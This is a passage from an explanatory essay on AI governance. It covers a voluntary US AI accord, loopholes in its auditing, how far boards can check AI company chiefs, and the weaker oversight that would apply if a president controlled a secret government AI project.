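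OpenAI already had a board committee and much of the rest, so the regular outside audit may be its largest change. None of the four layers includes an express power to stop a training run or a release. They also don't require anyone to publish a bad audit, so a chief executive could disregard one without the public knowing.

The committee's independence will also vary between companies. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, so he can replace directors who oppose him. A president who could dismiss a safety board's members at will would have much the same power over the board.

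The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. Kumari points out in *US AI accord* that it does not appoint a common auditor or specify how to test a model, so each company can choose its own examiner. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) called this kind of gap a "giant loophole" and asked who would audit the auditors. Her firm sells AI assessments and would gain from stricter standards, but the question is fair because an auditor who wants the contract renewed has a reason to be lenient.

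There has been little formal follow-up so far. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, and the signatories accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) links the accord to Jay Clayton's Super Intelligence Force, whose report is due around the start of February 2027.

### If a president were in charge

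A company's board can reverse its chief executive's decision or dismiss him. OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 because they no longer trusted him to be candid with them. Almost all the employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. So even the power to dismiss is weaker than it looks when staff and investors side with the chief executive. A president has no board above him. Congress can cut off the project's money or impeach him, but either would probably take far longer than a training run.

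OpenAI's directors also have a narrower duty than a president, because they must decide safety questions by the company's mission alone. A president may weigh military advantage, jobs and his party's chances at the next election. Some of those considerations are legitimate, and voters chose him to weigh them. If voters can eventually find out about it, a president's override therefore has a better claim to be democratic than one by Altman, whom nobody elected.

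The public would have fewer ways to find out about safety problems with a secret government model. People discovered the fault in GPT-4o by using it, and learned about the Indian test because a former employee spoke to a newspaper. A secret model would have no public users, and an employee who described it to a reporter could go to prison. State and European rules that require OpenAI to publish its safety procedures might not apply to a classified federal project.

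Anthropic said it dropped the pledge because it could not make competitors such as OpenAI and Google stop when it did. A president is better able to deal with this problem because he could ask Congress to restrain every American developer at once and could negotiate with China. He should therefore have to show what he has done to slow the race before he cites the race as a reason to override the board.

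Congress could also put the rules beyond the president's control by writing them into a statute. A president would then need both houses of Congress to agree to remove a waiting period, whereas Anthropic needed only its own board's approval to drop its pledge to pause.
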